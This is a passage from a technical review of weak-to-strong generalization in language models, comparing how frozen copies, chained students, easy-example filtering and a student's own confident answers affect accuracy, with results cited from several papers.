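Some of the chess students ended up less accurate than they had been before fine-tuning. In those cases, a copy frozen before fine-tuning would have given better targets than the student's current predictions. Because the chess labels were hard, a hard self-target would preserve a disagreement on a free logit only if α exceeded its usual maximum of 0.5.

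A frozen copy helps only if the model can already do the task. In *Trust Functions*, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model answered 73.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly before any training, while its supervisor scored 43.1%, so a frozen copy would have been a much better source of labels. Training on randomly selected weak labels raised the student only to 74.7%, compared with 81.2% for true labels. On chess, the untrained models scored zero in the study's test, so a frozen copy would have been useless. Burns and colleagues likewise found that most of their models did poorly on language tasks when simply prompted, but the largest, given a few examples, rivaled fine-tuned models on many tasks.

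Burns and colleagues tried crossing the capability gap in steps. They trained a slightly larger model on the weak labels, used its labels to train a larger one, and so on. This raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. In *Trust Functions*, training through a chain of students raised the accuracy of the final 14-billion-parameter model from 38.1% to 39.1% without filtering and from 44.1% to 48.2% with filtering. Each student in a chain has a smaller lead over its supervisor, so adding a hard self-target at every step may help less than adding one in a single large step.

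### Hard examples and generated answers

Training on easy examples is one way to avoid unreliable labels, but it can make a strong student less accurate. *Trust Functions* tested this with a random sample of chess puzzles whose difficulty ratings had the same distribution as those of the easier puzzles its filter preferred. Compared with training on fully random puzzles, training on this sample raised accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8% for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and from 27.0% to 29.7% for one with 4 billion. It lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 32.7% at 8 billion and from 38.1% to 35.9% at 14 billion. The larger students apparently benefited from the harder puzzles, even though the weak labels still contained errors.

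Burns and colleagues found a similar limit with perfect labels. Models trained only on easy chess puzzles did about as well on the hardest puzzles as before training, or slightly worse. Training first on reliable easy labels therefore doesn't guarantee that the student's own predictions will be good targets on hard examples. But on language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well overall.

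*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* uses the student's own predictions as targets to restore hard examples that filtering removed. Its supervisors solved math problems by writing out their reasoning, which gave no single probability for each answer. The paper therefore had the supervisor attempt each problem ten times and measured confidence as the share of attempts that reached the most common answer. Filtering by this measure removed many of the harder problems. At the strictest threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

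A fresh copy of the strong model then trained on a set that also included the student's most consistent answers to the discarded problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model supervised a 67-billion-parameter one. The table shows accuracy in percent at each stage.

| Models and task | Plain training | Filtered weak labels | With the student's confident answers added |
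|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.20 | 80.28 | 81.50 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.2 | 34.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.39 | 71.11 | 72.94 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 |

(The paper prints 18.2% for plain training with Llama 3 on MATH, but its stated PGR of 36% implies 23.2%.)

Most of the improvement came from filtering the weak labels. The student's own answers added between 0.6 and 1.8 points, or 10% to 19% of the total gain. On the 500 MATH test problems, they added six correct answers for Llama 3 and three for DeepSeek. The gains are the best over several filter thresholds, so they may be slightly inflated. Still, all four are positive, which suggests that agreement among repeated attempts identifies at least some correct answers on problems where the supervisor was unsure.

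Reusing all of the student's answers worked less well. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks, including math, planning and logical reasoning. Only the student was right more often than only the supervisor was. Each student then relabeled the training questions, and a second student trained on those answers, which amounts to a hard frozen target with α = 1. The second student answered fewer questions correctly than the first.

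Training on both sets of labels worked better than training on the student's labels alone but worse than training on the weak labels alone. If the combined set includes every question twice, once with each model's answer, its average gradient is the same as that of a blended target at α = 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues found that the student's labels were more accurate than the supervisor's but made worse training data. They attribute this to overconfidence, which they infer partly from questions that the supervisor answered correctly and the student still got wrong. They argue that training the student on its own answers strengthens these errors and narrows the range of what it learns from. They did not test a confidence loss that changes with the student during training, but their result gives reason to be cautious about the break-even rule.

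### Which errors the student inherits

A student may fail to copy some of its supervisor's errors, but it can easily copy its own, since it already gives those answers. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study the difference between a supervisor's errors and those the student inherits, using squared loss and a linear student. In the simplest case, the student learns exactly the part of the labels that its features can represent. Its error is then

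student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

where A is the error the student would have with true labels. The student therefore beats its supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error that it cannot represent is larger than A. In one of their examples, weak labels with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6. These numbers fit A = 2 and a supervisor's error with two parts, 4 and 1, of which the student inherits one.

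In this model, a more capable student has more features, which makes A smaller but also lets the student represent more of the supervisor's errors. If it could represent everything, A would be 0 and the student would inherit the full error of 5. However, the larger models that Burns and colleagues tested copied fewer errors, perhaps because they trained on limited data and pretraining had already given them better answers. The theory includes neither of these factors. It also assumes a linear learner, which rules out rounding, so it does not apply directly to hard self-targets.

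Li and Cai also proved that it is generally impossible to tell from unlabeled data whether a student will beat its supervisor. They give an example in which the supervisors' and students' predictions are the same in two situations, but training on one supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 in the first and lowers it by 3 in the second. The break-even rule has the same limitation. Comparing the two models' answers gives d, but estimating r requires true labels for some of the disagreements.

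A small labeled sample is enough to show that r is above one half if the student is right much more often than not. If it is right in 69 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements, the 95% interval for r is roughly 0.60 to 0.78. If r is 0.55, distinguishing it from one half takes about 400 labels. When people can label only the easier examples, the estimate applies only to those, and r may be lower on the hard ones.
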